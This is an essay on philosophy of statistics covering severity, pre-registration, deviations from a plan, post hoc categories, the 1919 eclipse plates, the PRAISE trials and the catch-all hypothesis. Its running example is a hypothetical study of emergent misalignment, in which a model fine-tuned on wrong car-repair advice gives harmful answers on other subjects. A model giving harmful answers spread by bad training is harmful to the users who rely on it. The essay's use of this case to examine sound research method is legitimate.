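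These figures all concern only one possible error, that the harmful answers fell where they did by chance. If the real cause was machinery's resemblance to car repair, or a harsh grader, machinery would still have had about 4 harmful answers, and the data would have fitted the category "technical subjects" just as well. The test has almost no severity against these errors, and naming the category in the plan would not have changed that. A second grader would help, as would questions on a technical subject that has little in common with car repair, such as computer networking.

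### The case against counting results that never occurred

Severity depends on what result a test would have given with other data. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as data arrive, consider it a mistake to judge evidence this way. They rely on the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence the data provide about competing hypotheses is contained in the hypotheses' likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data.

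The principle has some intuitive appeal. Suppose two laboratories each collect 100 observations and get identical results, but one had planned to collect 100 and the other had planned to stop at the first significant result. It seems odd that one should have better evidence because of what somebody intended. In a passage that Mayo quotes in *Severe Testing* (2025), Edwards, Lindman and Savage accept that the stopping plan makes no difference to what the data mean. Rosenkrantz, whom she also quotes, concludes the same about whether anyone thought of the hypothesis beforehand. Mayo replies that a stopping rule is no more private than a sample size. Both affect how often a procedure goes wrong, whatever anyone was thinking.

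One hypothesis about the car-repair data is that the model gives harmful answers to 16% of machinery questions and 3.4% of the others. Another is that it gives them to 5% of questions on every subject. The first makes the observed pattern about 13 times as probable as the second does, and on the scale that Bayesians commonly use, a ratio above 10 is strong evidence. This ratio is the same whether or not the plan mentioned machinery. But if harmful answers occur at random, regardless of subject, about 19% of studies with 10 harmful answers will contain some subject with a ratio at least this high.

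Tailoring a hypothesis more closely to the data raises the ratio further. The statistician Barnard pointed out that one can always propose that things had to turn out exactly as they did. That hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, the highest possible.

The best Bayesian answer is to compare different hypotheses. Nobody had any reason to single out machinery before the study, so a fairer alternative to "5% everywhere" is that one of the eight subjects, each equally likely, has a rate of 16%. Averaging over the eight lowers the ratio from 13 to about 2, depending a little on where the other six harmful answers fell. A ratio that low is hardly evidence at all, and calculating it doesn't require considering data that never occurred.

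Mayo objects to fixing the problem with prior beliefs because, she says, searching makes the test less able to expose errors, not the hypothesis less believable. A plausible hypothesis found by searching can be as badly tested as an implausible one. That is a fair objection to a researcher who picks a winner and then discounts it by personal judgment. It is weaker against the averaged comparison, which anyone could have written down before the study. But averaging requires a list of the hypotheses that were considered. If the team did not record which groupings it considered, a Bayesian has to invent that list after seeing the data. Calculating severity also requires a record of the search.

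### A Bayesian account of severity

In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) agree with Mayo that scientific tests should be severe, but they argue that severity depends on the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. They measure evidence with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The 13 above is a Bayes factor for two hypotheses that each state exact rates. They consider a test severe if the two hypotheses make specific and sharply different predictions, so that the experiment is likely to give strong evidence for one of them and unlikely to mislead.

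They illustrate this with an imaginary trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. Under a vague hypothesis, the first treatment succeeds in fewer than half of patients and the second in more than half. Under a specific one, the success rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. Suppose a quarter of patients recover under the first treatment and three quarters under the second. Compared with a model that allows any success rates, the specific hypothesis gets a Bayes factor of 4.37 with only four patients per treatment, while the vague one gets 3.89 with twenty per treatment.

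They also calculate the risk of misleading evidence at the planning stage. In one design with 36 people in each of two groups and a real effect of moderate size, the data would wrongly favour "no effect" 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time. With 190 people per group, the risk of misleading evidence falls to 1% or less.

This advice is useful for the car-repair team. Their hypothesis, "Harm spreads to technical subjects", leaves "technical" undefined and gives no rate. A prediction of 12–20% for five listed subjects and less than 4% for the rest would be much easier to refute and more impressive if it held.

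Van Dongen and colleagues admit that, once the data are in, the Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe. Yet they also propose that a claim has evidence in its favour only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the design made misleading evidence improbable. Mayo finds this inconsistent, because making the design an extra condition for having evidence contradicts the likelihood principle, the principle that the likelihoods contain all the evidence.

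When two exact hypotheses are both named in advance and one of them is true, the probability that the data will favour the other by a factor of more than c is mathematically guaranteed to be below 1/c. For a factor of 13, this is less than 8%. One could therefore defend the Bayesian account of severity by saying that good planning makes the later correction unnecessary. But the guarantee fails if the researcher picks the hypothesis after seeing the data, as the figure of 19% for the eight subjects shows. The account therefore suits a study that goes to plan better than one with an unforeseen outcome.

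Mayo also objects that a claim can beat one rival without being well tested, and she uses one of her opponents' own examples to show it. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it gives the claim that 90% of swans are white an infinite advantage over that rival. But one swan is almost no evidence about whether the figure is 90%, 60% or 30%. Similarly, "technical subjects" can easily beat "harm falls at random" without having been compared with "the grader is harsh on machinery". Mayo's account avoids this problem by testing a claim against everything else in the model. However, somebody has to put the harsh grader into the model, and neither the calculation of 0.81 nor the Bayes factor includes it.

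Van Dongen and colleagues also attack Mayo's account directly, using her example of a water plant whose cooling system leaks water into the surrounding ecosystem. The normal temperature is 150 degrees Fahrenheit, anything above 153 is an emergency, and 100 readings average 152. The claim that the true temperature exceeds 153 gets a severity of only 0.16, because if the true temperature were 153, the average would be higher than 152 about 84% of the time. They point out that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though a reading of 152 would then obviously call for urgent action.

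Mayo replies that the low normal temperature would be no reason to believe the water was hotter than 153 degrees, and that a reading 52 standard errors above normal would first suggest a broken thermometer. She is right about the evidence. Severity alone does not tell anyone what to do, as her critics say, but the plant's managers can act on 152 degrees without believing that it is 153. She recommends that Bayesians who report a Bayes factor also state how severely the claim was tested, even if only in words.

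### Severity when the plan allows deviations

In August 2026, Mayo returned to pre-registration and gave two justifications for it. The logical one is that error probabilities no longer hold after an undisclosed search. The social one is that a public plan lets other people check whether there was such a search. She also noted a problem for followers of the likelihood principle who call for pre-registration. They can care about the risk of misleading evidence while planning a study, but it is unclear how a registered plan should matter to them once they have the results.

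Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, disputes the social justification in two ways. The first draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, from whom Mayo took the word "severity". Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. This ratio does not depend on how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis, so registering a plan adds nothing to it. Popper also required a sincere attempt at refutation, which Rubin takes to mean that the result should be improbable beforehand and that an accepted rival theory should predict something else. Other scientists can judge both conditions without knowing what the researcher had planned.

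Rubin is right about Popper's formula, but that is a reason not to use it here. If harmful answers are spread at random across subjects, the chance that 4 or more of the 10 concern machinery is about 2%, which looks improbable enough to satisfy the formula. The same result for any of the other seven subjects would have looked just as improbable. Requiring a rival theory is more helpful, because it would stop the car-repair team from counting its result as a test. No accepted theory of emergent misalignment predicts that harm will stay out of technical subjects, so the result does not support the team's category over any alternative.

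Rubin's second argument accepts Mayo's version of severity and concerns deviations from the plan. It has four steps:

1. In Mayo's account, severity depends on how a procedure would perform over many imagined repetitions.
2. Supporters of pre-registration call it "a plan, not a prison". They let researchers change the analysis when something unexpected makes the planned one invalid.
3. Over many repetitions, different samples would bring different surprises, and each might lead to a different test. Nobody knows how many such tests there are.
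4. The false-positive rate therefore rises by an unknown amount, and severity falls by an unknown amount, just as it would without a plan.

Rubin gives the example of a researcher who plans to use Student's t-test, which compares two averages and assumes that both groups vary equally, but switches to Welch's t-test when the groups turn out to vary unequally. The argument applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researchers would have departed from it had the data been different. Rubin argues that forbidding all deviations doesn't help, because the planned test would then be invalid for some samples. Rubin agrees that a fixed plan would make severity easier to judge, but thinks scientists rarely know enough to commit to one in advance. As an alternative, Rubin discusses drawing conclusions only about the analysis actually carried out, following the statistician Ronald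 Fisher.

The fourth step is weak because Rubin calculates the inflation as if every possible test gave the researcher another chance of a false positive. For two independent tests at the 0.05 level, that would raise the false positive rate to nearly 10%. But a researcher who switches from Student's test to Welch's uses only one of them on each sample. The long-run error rate is then an average of the two tests' rates, each taken over the samples in which the researcher uses that test. If every test's rate is 5%, the average is also 5%, even with a hundred possible tests. The rate rises when the researcher chooses a test because it gives the desired result.

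This reply has a limit, because researchers often look for a violated assumption only after a disappointing result. Even a valid reason for deviating from the plan may then have come to light only because of the outcome. Rubin is right that nobody can calculate the severity of such a study exactly. The plan is still useful because it shows readers what changed, so they can ask whether the researchers had already seen the results when they changed it. Rubin also discusses a proposal by the psychologist Daniël Lakens that other researchers judge a deviation by what the other defensible analyses would have shown. Rubin objects that this ignores the tests that other samples would have called for. That is true, but it matters less if every defensible analysis of the data at hand leads to the same conclusion.

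The car-repair team's decision about refusals is a deviation of this kind. If the team decides to leave them out before anyone has graded the answers, the number of harmful answers cannot have influenced the decision. If it decides afterwards, it should report the rate of harmful answers with and without the refusals.

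## Adding exceptions or new categories after a partly failed prediction

The car-repair team could change its reported number by leaving out refusals, or it could accept the 5% and argue about what it means. Its hypothesis was that training on wrong car-repair advice makes a model harmful in general, and it predicted at least 10% harmful answers. That prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, namely that the grader recognises harm, the fine-tuning took effect, and the 200 questions can elicit harmful answers. A result of 5% therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics experiments in 1906, and it also applies to experiments on language models.

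Results are harder to interpret when a hypothesis makes several predictions and only some of them fail, which is a partial falsification. Suppose the team had also predicted that its model would give more harmful answers than a copy trained on correct advice, and that the copy gave 1 harmful answer to the same 200 questions. This second prediction held, but it was much easier to fulfil than the one that failed, so the hypothesis isn't half right. The second prediction would have come true up to half the time even if the wrong advice had made no difference. However, it only required the model to give more harmful answers than the copy, and the actual gap of 10 to 1 is stronger evidence than that, since chance would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction only about 0.5% of the time. The training therefore probably did cause some harmful answers outside car repair, though fewer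 than the team expected.

### Five ways to respond

The team could blame the grader. If the grader missed half of the harmful answers, the true count is 20 out of 200, or exactly 10%. The team can check this by regrading all 200 answers. It has to include all of them because rechecking only the 190 that the grader passed as harmless can only raise the count.

A paper could also attribute the failed prediction to another auxiliary assumption, such as the assumption that the fine-tuning was strong enough. The separate car-repair questions provide a check. If the model gives harmful answers to 60% of them, the fine-tuning worked and this explanation fails. If it gives harmful answers to only 5%, the study hardly tested whether harm spreads to other topics.

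Researchers can also narrow the hypothesis, for example by saying that harm spreads only to questions that ask for instructions. The narrower hypothesis may be true, but each restriction removes cases in which it could have failed. After enough restrictions, it covers only the answers researchers based it on.

The team could also call the result a near miss. This would be reasonable for 18 harmful answers (9%), because a model with a true rate of 10% would give 18 or fewer about 37% of the time. It would not be reasonable for 10 harmful answers, because a model with that rate would very rarely give so few.

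Finally, the team could invent a category, as it did with "harm spreads to technical subjects". This goes further than narrowing the scope, because other researchers may sort their own results by the new category. If it came from a chance cluster of four answers, the mistake will spread to their studies.

### Rules that always save the hypothesis

Any of these responses can be right. Mayo asks how often the procedure behind the response would protect a false hypothesis. She describes a rule that deals with every anomaly by adding an auxiliary hypothesis. Write H for the main hypothesis and A(x) for an auxiliary built from the data x to make them agree with H. The rule always outputs "H and A(x)":

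- If 5% of answers are harmful, harm spreads, but only to technical subjects.
- If none are harmful, harm spreads, but the fine-tuning was too weak.
- If the model refuses most questions, harm spreads, but the refusals hide it.

The rule changes the auxiliary each time but always keeps H, even if H is false. Applying it therefore doesn't test H, however well each conclusion fits the data.

Few teams are this stubborn, but excusing only some failures also weakens a test. Suppose that harm does not spread and that the team's prediction would then fail 95% of the time. If the team finds an acceptable excuse for 80% of those failures, it would give up the false hypothesis only 19% of the time, which lowers the severity of the test from 0.95 to 0.19.

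Mayo leaves open that such an excuse may be right. A researcher may be able to defend it by other means, and a better rule could have led to the same conclusion. For example, one team might blame weak fine-tuning whenever it dislikes a result, while another does so only when fewer than 30% of the car-repair answers are harmful. Both could report that the fine-tuning was too weak, but only the second team would have had to drop that excuse if 30% or more of the answers had been harmful.

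### The blurred plates of 1919

Scientists made a famous legitimate exception when they tested Einstein's theory of gravity during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, uses it to show that scientists can find an excuse for a failed prediction in the data and still justify it with the same data. Before the eclipse expeditions left, the astronomer Arthur Eddington listed three possible results "apart from surprises". Starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds if Einstein was right, by 0.87 arcseconds if light obeyed Newton's law of gravity, or not at all.

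Two expeditions took three telescopes. At Sobral in Brazil, a telescope with a 4-inch lens gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds, with a standard error of 0.18. The telescope on the island of Principe gave 1.61, with a standard error of 0.45. But a second telescope at Sobral, an astrograph, gave 0.93, close to Newton's value. The astronomers discarded that result, saying that the sun's heat had distorted the mirror, a possibility that Eddington's list of three outcomes had not covered.

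They had good evidence for it, most of it from the suspect photographic plates themselves. The star images were blurred, but plates taken at night with the same unadjusted telescope were sharp. A change of focus also alters a photograph's scale, which can mimic the bending of light. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, point out that the eclipse report gave two values for these plates, 0.93 if the scale had changed and 1.52 if the images were merely distorted. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) observes that the plates therefore agreed with Newton only if the telescope had malfunctioned.

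New data could not have replaced this check, because a later eclipse would not show what had happened to the mirror that morning. Mayo (1996), in *Hunting and Snooping*, likewise argues that the data in hand often test the assumptions behind a statistical test better than a new experiment would.

The order of events also counts in the astronomers' favour. They developed four of the plates at 3 a.m. on the day after the eclipse, recorded the "serious change of focus" and doubted that the plates would be of much use. The surviving sheets of measurements begin on 2 September, according to *Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick, 2007). The observers therefore doubted the plates about three months before anyone at Greenwich worked out which theory the plates supported.

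In 1980, the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias. They saw no decisive reason to reject the Sobral astrograph while keeping the Principe telescope, whose measurements seemed to them about equally good. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that Earman and Glymour had mistaken the scatter among the astrograph's individual results, 0.48 arcseconds, for the uncertainty of the average, which also has to include systematic errors such as a distorted mirror. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also combined all three sets of data in several standard ways. Every combination gave a value slightly but not significantly above Einstein's, so the conclusion did not depend on discarding the astrograph's plates.

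Kennefick adds that Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, made the decision, not Eddington. Dyson oversaw the Sobral measurements at Greenwich, and he doubted Einstein's theory. There was a sound reason for setting the plates aside, but Dyson was tempted to bring them back when they improved the answer. In a draft of the report, he averaged the two Sobral results and noted that the mean, 1.83, was very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to combine a result that disagreed with one that agreed and so "obtain still better agreement".

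Defenders of Newton made up exceptions too. They accepted that the bending was real but said something other than gravity had caused it. Alexander Anderson suggested that the moon's shadow had cooled the air. Eddington replied that this would have taken a much larger drop in temperature than anyone had observed. H. F. Newall proposed that the sun's outer atmosphere had acted as a lens. F. A. Lindemann answered that this would need far more matter than the atmosphere's brightness allowed, and that so much matter would have burned up passing comets. Oliver Lodge had promised before the eclipse to save Newton's theory by adjusting the properties of the ether, the medium supposed to carry light. Announcing his exception in advance didn't help him, because the adjustments he needed were inconsistent with one another.

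### What an amended theory has to predict

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, proposed a general test for such amendments in 1970. He thought scientists were often right to protect their central hypotheses by changing auxiliary assumptions, but he required the amended theory to predict something new. He called a series of changes theoretically progressive if each one does this, and empirically progressive if some of the new predictions also come true. He called a series degenerating if it only explains facts already known.

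Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known one did not move as Newton's theory predicted, and both amendments made a new prediction. For Uranus, he calculated where the unknown planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. He later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found it.

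Only some of the car-repair team's responses lead to new predictions. If the grader missed half of the harmful answers, a careful second grading should find about ten more. If the fine-tuning was too weak, stronger fine-tuning should push the rate above 10%. Calling 5% a near miss gives the team nothing new to test, and the "technical subjects" explanation can't be tested until the team has said which subjects it means.

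Lakatos's test is less useful for deciding when to give up, because he set no deadline and a degenerating series may always recover with its next amendment. When experiments take only an afternoon, a team can also quickly test ten new predictions, report the two that come true and call its theory progressive, so somebody has to count the failures as well.

### Does prediction count for more than accommodation?

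Lakatos's test reflects an old dispute about whether a successful prediction is better evidence than accommodation, which means fitting a theory to known facts. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher William Whewell believed successful predictions gave a theory special support, while John Stuart Mill thought they impressed mainly the uninformed. Mayo begins with the February 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, but few people believed them, because the news had already reported the explosion. Less than a week later, a number stamped on a piece of wreckage led investigators to the man who had rented the van that carried the bomb. The investigators had also worked backwards from known facts, but the number, like the dent in Mayo's car, pointed to hardly anyone else.

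Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* quotes the philosopher Ronald Giere, who took the extreme position that facts used to build a hypothesis provide no evidence for it, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Marsha's measurement of her desk is a counterexample.

Choi discusses Patrick Maher's more moderate position that successful prediction matters because it is a sign of a reliable method. In Maher's thought experiment, Peter correctly predicts 99 coin tosses, while Adel watches the same tosses and writes them down. Both then predict that the next toss will be heads. We should be almost sure that Peter is right and give Adel a one-half probability of being right, although their full lists of 100 tosses are identical. Choi adds that a researcher's track record can mislead us if it leaves out the failures. So besides protecting a single test, pre-registration lets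 readers see how often a laboratory's predictions come true.

Scholars also disagree about what makes evidence new. A fact could count as new because nobody knew it before, because no other theory predicted it, or because the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Scientists had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades when Einstein explained it in 1915, but he had not built his theory to fit it, and they counted it strongly in his favour. The historian Stephen Brush, whom Mayo cites, argues that Mercury's orbit was better evidence than the newly discovered bending of light because it was old. Other scientists had already spent years trying and failing to explain the orbit another way, whereas they had only begun to look for other explanations of the bending.

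The third meaning, known as use-novelty, leads to a puzzle that Alan Musgrave raised. Suppose one scientist builds a theory from two sets of data, and another arrives at the same theory from the first set alone. The second set then seems to support the theory in one scientist's hands but not in the other's. John Worrall's answer, as Choi reports it, is to ask whether anyone needed the data to construct the theory. If a published theory already implied that harm spreads to technical subjects, the car-repair team would not have needed its four machinery answers to reach that category, and they would be some evidence for it. (This assumes that the team didn't look through twenty theories for one that fitted.)

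Mayo thinks that novelty matters only when its absence makes a test less severe. *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* (Hudson, 2003) uses the same eclipse to defend use-novelty against her. Mayo's argument is stronger for the blurred plates, where the astronomers plainly used the data to find the fault. But applying her view requires knowing how the hypothesis came about, and a reader who can't find that out has good reason to prefer a dated prediction.

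### Reasons for departing from a plan

Some responses to a surprise also require a change in the registered analysis. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, gives five grounds for such a change: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the discovery that an auxiliary hypothesis is false. Lakens holds that a deviation can either raise or lower the severity of a test. In the car-repair study, each ground could do both:

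| Ground | What happens | A change that raises severity | A change that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The provider updates the model halfway through | Put all 200 questions to one version | Keep the half that shows more harm |
| Error in the plan | One passage gives a threshold as 20%, all others as 2% | Correct it to match the other passages | "Correct" a threshold because the result missed it |
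| Missing information | The plan does not say what to do when the grader returns no verdict | Have someone who hasn't seen the totals grade those answers | Count them as harmful because the total is low |
| Violated assumption | Forty questions are near-copies of one another | Count each set of copies as one question | Drop copies only where the answers were harmless |
| False auxiliary hypothesis | The grader often disagrees with human graders | Switch to a grader that agrees with them | Try several graders and keep the one with the preferred count |

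A team that departs from its plan needs a good reason, and it also has to choose the replacement without regard to its effect on the result. But following the plan can be worse than changing it. If the grader does not recognise harm, a team that keeps using it because it was in the plan is running a test that had little chance of succeeding.

The last ground needs the most care, because a team that always saves its hypothesis will cite it every time. The team should be able to say what its check of the auxiliary hypothesis found and what it would have concluded from the opposite result.

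### The PRAISE trials

Two trials of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine show that an exception can look convincing and still be wrong. In the first, PRAISE-1, Packer and colleagues gave the drug or a placebo to 1,153 patients with severe chronic heart failure. *Effect of amlodipine on morbidity and mortality in severe chronic heart failure* reports death rates of 33% with amlodipine and 38% with the placebo, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.07). The drug also did not significantly reduce the trial's main outcome, which combined deaths with hospital stays for heart problems.

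The results differed greatly when the researchers separated patients by the cause of their heart failure. Amlodipine made no difference to patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. Among the others, it cut the risk of death by 46%, with a p-value below 0.001.

*Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights* (Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparison by cause of heart failure was the main subgroup analysis named in advance, and that the trial had randomised the two kinds of patients separately. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.004). The explanation soon offered, which Packer and colleagues now call "imagined", was that these patients might have spasms in the small vessels of the heart that a drug like amlodipine could relieve.

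The original report said only that the possible benefit needed further study, which the researchers then carried out in PRAISE-2. The same investigators, using the same protocol and dose, enrolled 1,654 patients whose heart failure was not caused by ischaemic disease and followed them for a median of 33 months. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports 278 deaths in the amlodipine group and 262 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.29, so the drug had no detectable benefit. When the researchers pooled these patients with the matching group from PRAISE-1, the ratio was 0.97. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the first trial supplied only about a sixth of the evidence in the pooled estimate.

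When Packer presented the second trial, he said the earlier benefit was most likely due to chance, according to Relias Media's *CHF drug trials are highlight of ACC 2000*. A chance result with a p-value below 0.001 is rare in any one trial, but researchers run many heart-failure trials, each with several subgroups, and a result of this size is what prompts a second trial. Packer and colleagues list other planned subgroup results that later trials did not confirm. In one trial of perindopril, for instance, patients who had already had a heart attack showed a 62% reduction in risk. The list includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often later trials confirm such findings.

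Packer and colleagues would place some trust in a subgroup result only if the treatment worked in the trial as a whole and later trials repeated the subgroup finding. PRAISE-1 met neither condition. Its subgroup comparison was planned, so the result did not come from a search through many subgroups, but it could still have arisen by chance. The car-repair team has a p-value of 0.024 for a group it had not planned to examine, which is much weaker evidence than Packer's team had.

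### When a post hoc category is legitimate

The blurred plates and the PRAISE trials suggest four criteria for a category that researchers define after seeing their results:

- The rule behind it could have gone against the authors.
- Someone can apply it without knowing the result.
- Evidence independent of the outcome supports it.
- It predicts new data.

Excluding blurred plates could have gone against Einstein's supporters, since the rule would also have excluded a blurred plate showing the 1.75 arcseconds he predicted. But a rule that could have gone against the researchers who added it can still be poor. When subject makes no difference, the car-repair team's search through eight subjects finds nothing 81% of the time, so it could easily have disappointed the team, but a 19% chance of a false positive is still too high. The rule has to be likely to go against the researchers if they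 are wrong. This criterion does not apply to plain estimates, such as a confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9% for the true rate of harmful answers, because they are not used to protect a hypothesis.

Applying a category without knowing the result is easy in principle. The team can give someone the 200 questions, without the answers, to sort into technical and non-technical. But a category can pass this check and still be worthless. "Questions that contain the word *torque*" is clear, but the team might have chosen it because three harmful answers happened to follow such questions. The check can also be too strict, because nobody can identify blurred plates without looking at them, or refusals without reading the answers. In these cases, it is enough that the person sorting doesn't know which way each case would push the conclusion. For example, an astronomer can see that an image is blurred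 without measuring how far the star has moved.

A plausible explanation is easy to mistake for independent evidence. Spasms in small vessels would have explained the PRAISE-1 result, but that explanation came after the result and had no other support. Evidence may also be less independent than it looks. A second grader built on the same language model as the first could grade answers about machinery harshly for the same reason. But a strong enough pattern can make chance a poor explanation without outside support. Five harmful answers about machinery would have done so, though the team would still have needed other evidence to find the cause.

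New data mattered most in the PRAISE trials, where the supposed benefit could have met the first two criteria and failed only when the researchers tried to repeat it. But a successful prediction can also mislead. If a grader marks machinery questions too harshly, having it mark 300 new ones will reproduce the high rate, and the team will mistake this for a successful replication. The new test has to change whatever might have caused a false result the first time. When an exception concerns a single past event, a new prediction may be impossible or irrelevant. The claim about the mirror at Sobral concerned one morning in 1919, and the evidence for it came from the plates and from the telescope's behaviour at night.

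By these criteria, the team can publish "harm spreads to technical subjects" as a hypothesis but not yet as a finding. Two people sorting the questions might disagree about whether tax software or home wiring counts as technical, and the only evidence for the category is the four answers that suggested it.

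## Results that none of the listed hypotheses covers

Even if the car-repair team sets "technical subjects" aside, it still has to decide what the 5% means for its three registered hypotheses. It could compare the three with one another. A Bayesian team would start with a prior probability for each hypothesis, its degree of belief before the experiment, and multiply it by the probability of the result under that hypothesis. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the posterior probability, the degree of belief after the experiment.

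Suppose the priors were 0.47 for "harm spreads", 0.32 for "harm stays in car repair" and 0.21 for "no effect". Allowing for chance and grading errors, the team puts the probability of an overall rate between 2% and 10% at 0.05 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.02 under the third. After the 5% result, the posterior for "harm spreads" rises to about 0.54, even though such a result was unlikely under that hypothesis.

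This happens because the division at the end makes the posteriors add up to 1 whatever the result was. If all three hypotheses had made the result a thousand times less probable, the products and their sum would have shrunk by the same factor, and the posteriors would be the same. The comparison therefore can't show that all the listed hypotheses did badly, only which of them did best.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives a starker example. A researcher considers three models, and the data leave them with posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks almost certain. But suppose a fourth model, which the researcher hasn't thought of, is a thousand times more probable given the data than the other three together. If the researcher had included it, the third model's posterior probability would have been about 0.001.

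### The catch-all hypothesis

Adding "something else" to a list of hypotheses makes the list complete. Philosophers call this addition the catch-all hypothesis, a term from Abner Shimony. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's medical example, the catch-all is that a patient's symptoms come from some disease the doctor has not listed. A catch-all makes no definite prediction, so it is unclear how probable the data would be if it were true.

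Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962 and reposted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Leonard Savage said that a list of hypotheses can always be completed by adding "something else", although the probability of a particular result under that hypothesis will be vague. George Barnard said that nobody knows the probability that a penny comes up heads, given "something else".

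The car-repair team can see how much this matters by giving the catch-all a prior of 0.05, scaling down the other priors to make room, and trying three values for the missing probability:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a 2–10% result | Posterior if "something else" gives 0.2 | Posterior if it gives 0.5 | Posterior if it gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
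| Harm stays in car repair | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| No effect | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Something else | 0.05 | unknown | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

After the same 5% result, "something else" can be a minor possibility or the most probable hypothesis, depending on how likely the result is assumed to be under it. Choosing a likelihood of 0.9 because the result occurred would be fitting the catch-all to the data. If all rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely under "something else", a result between 2% and 10% would have a probability of 0.08, and the posterior for "something else" would be only 0.09. If the assumed likelihood were below about 0.044, the result would be evidence against "something else".

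The prior is just as hard to choose. If "something else" gives the result a probability of 0.5, a prior of 0.01 leads to a posterior of 0.10, and a prior of 0.20 leads to 0.74. So the team can't determine from the data alone how strongly to believe that the answer is missing from its list.

Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the 1962 discussion, thought Barnard's worry was unfounded. He said that a posterior gives probabilities only among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that we can add a new one if someone thinks of it later. Lindley was willing to reserve a prior of ε for hypotheses nobody had thought of yet. Barnard replied that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since ε usually denotes a small number and this prior could be anything up to 1.

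Barnard also saw a practical problem with Lindley's answer. If two teams each report a probability of one third for the same hypothesis, but one considered three alternatives and the other considered ten, their figures are not comparable. Readers also tend to forget that the figures assume one of the listed hypotheses is true. Someone who sees "54% probability that harm spreads" in an abstract is unlikely to add that condition.

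### Leaving the number out

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the probability of evidence under the catch-all "utterly intractable", since estimating it would mean predicting the future history of science. Salmon avoids the problem by comparing only two named theories at a time. The ratio of their posteriors is

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)],

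where E is the evidence. The catch-all appears in the sum by which each posterior is divided, and that sum cancels out of the ratio. In the car-repair table, "harm spreads" is 1.5 times as probable as "harm stays in car repair" in every column. It was also 1.5 times as probable before the experiment, so the result didn't help to choose between them.

The ratio is sound, but it can favour the better of two false theories. Salmon describes David Brewster, a British optician who in the 1830s still preferred the particle theory of light to the wave theory. Brewster knew that the particle theory had trouble with diffraction, but he had also discovered that a gas can absorb light of one colour and let through light of almost the same colour, which the wave theory could not explain. A ratio would still have favoured one of them, even though, as Salmon points out, both theories faced difficulties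 that neither could overcome.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report that Shimony advised giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Under what Shimony calls the tempering condition in *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, a seriously proposed hypothesis should instead get a prior high enough to give it a chance of being accepted once the evidence is in.

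The difficulty is defining "seriously". Shimony admits that a precise definition would be arbitrary and that a loose one would leave much to personal judgment. He suggests asking whether a proposal arose in circumstances that have produced good guesses in the past. A category that a team invents to explain four harmful answers doesn't obviously meet that standard, given how the planned subgroup finding in PRAISE-1 turned out. But Shimony also warns that if the mere possibility of some unspecified bias were enough to undermine every test, nobody could learn anything.

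### Adding a hypothesis after the data

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn these ideas into a method they call open-minded Bayesianism, which they illustrate with a food inspector. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. The probability of this is 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless and one in ten billion if it is careful. With equal priors, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she suspects that her test strips are contaminated and would show a positive result for anything.

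In the "vocal" version of the method, the inspector includes the catch-all in her calculations, using symbols for its prior, τ, and for the unknown probability it gives the evidence. She multiplies the prior of each named hypothesis by 1 − τ. She can't calculate a numerical posterior for any hypothesis, but the unknowns cancel in the ratios between the named hypotheses' posteriors, as they do for Salmon. In the "silent" version, she leaves the catch-all out and treats every probability as conditional on one of her listed hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version until a new hypothesis turns up.

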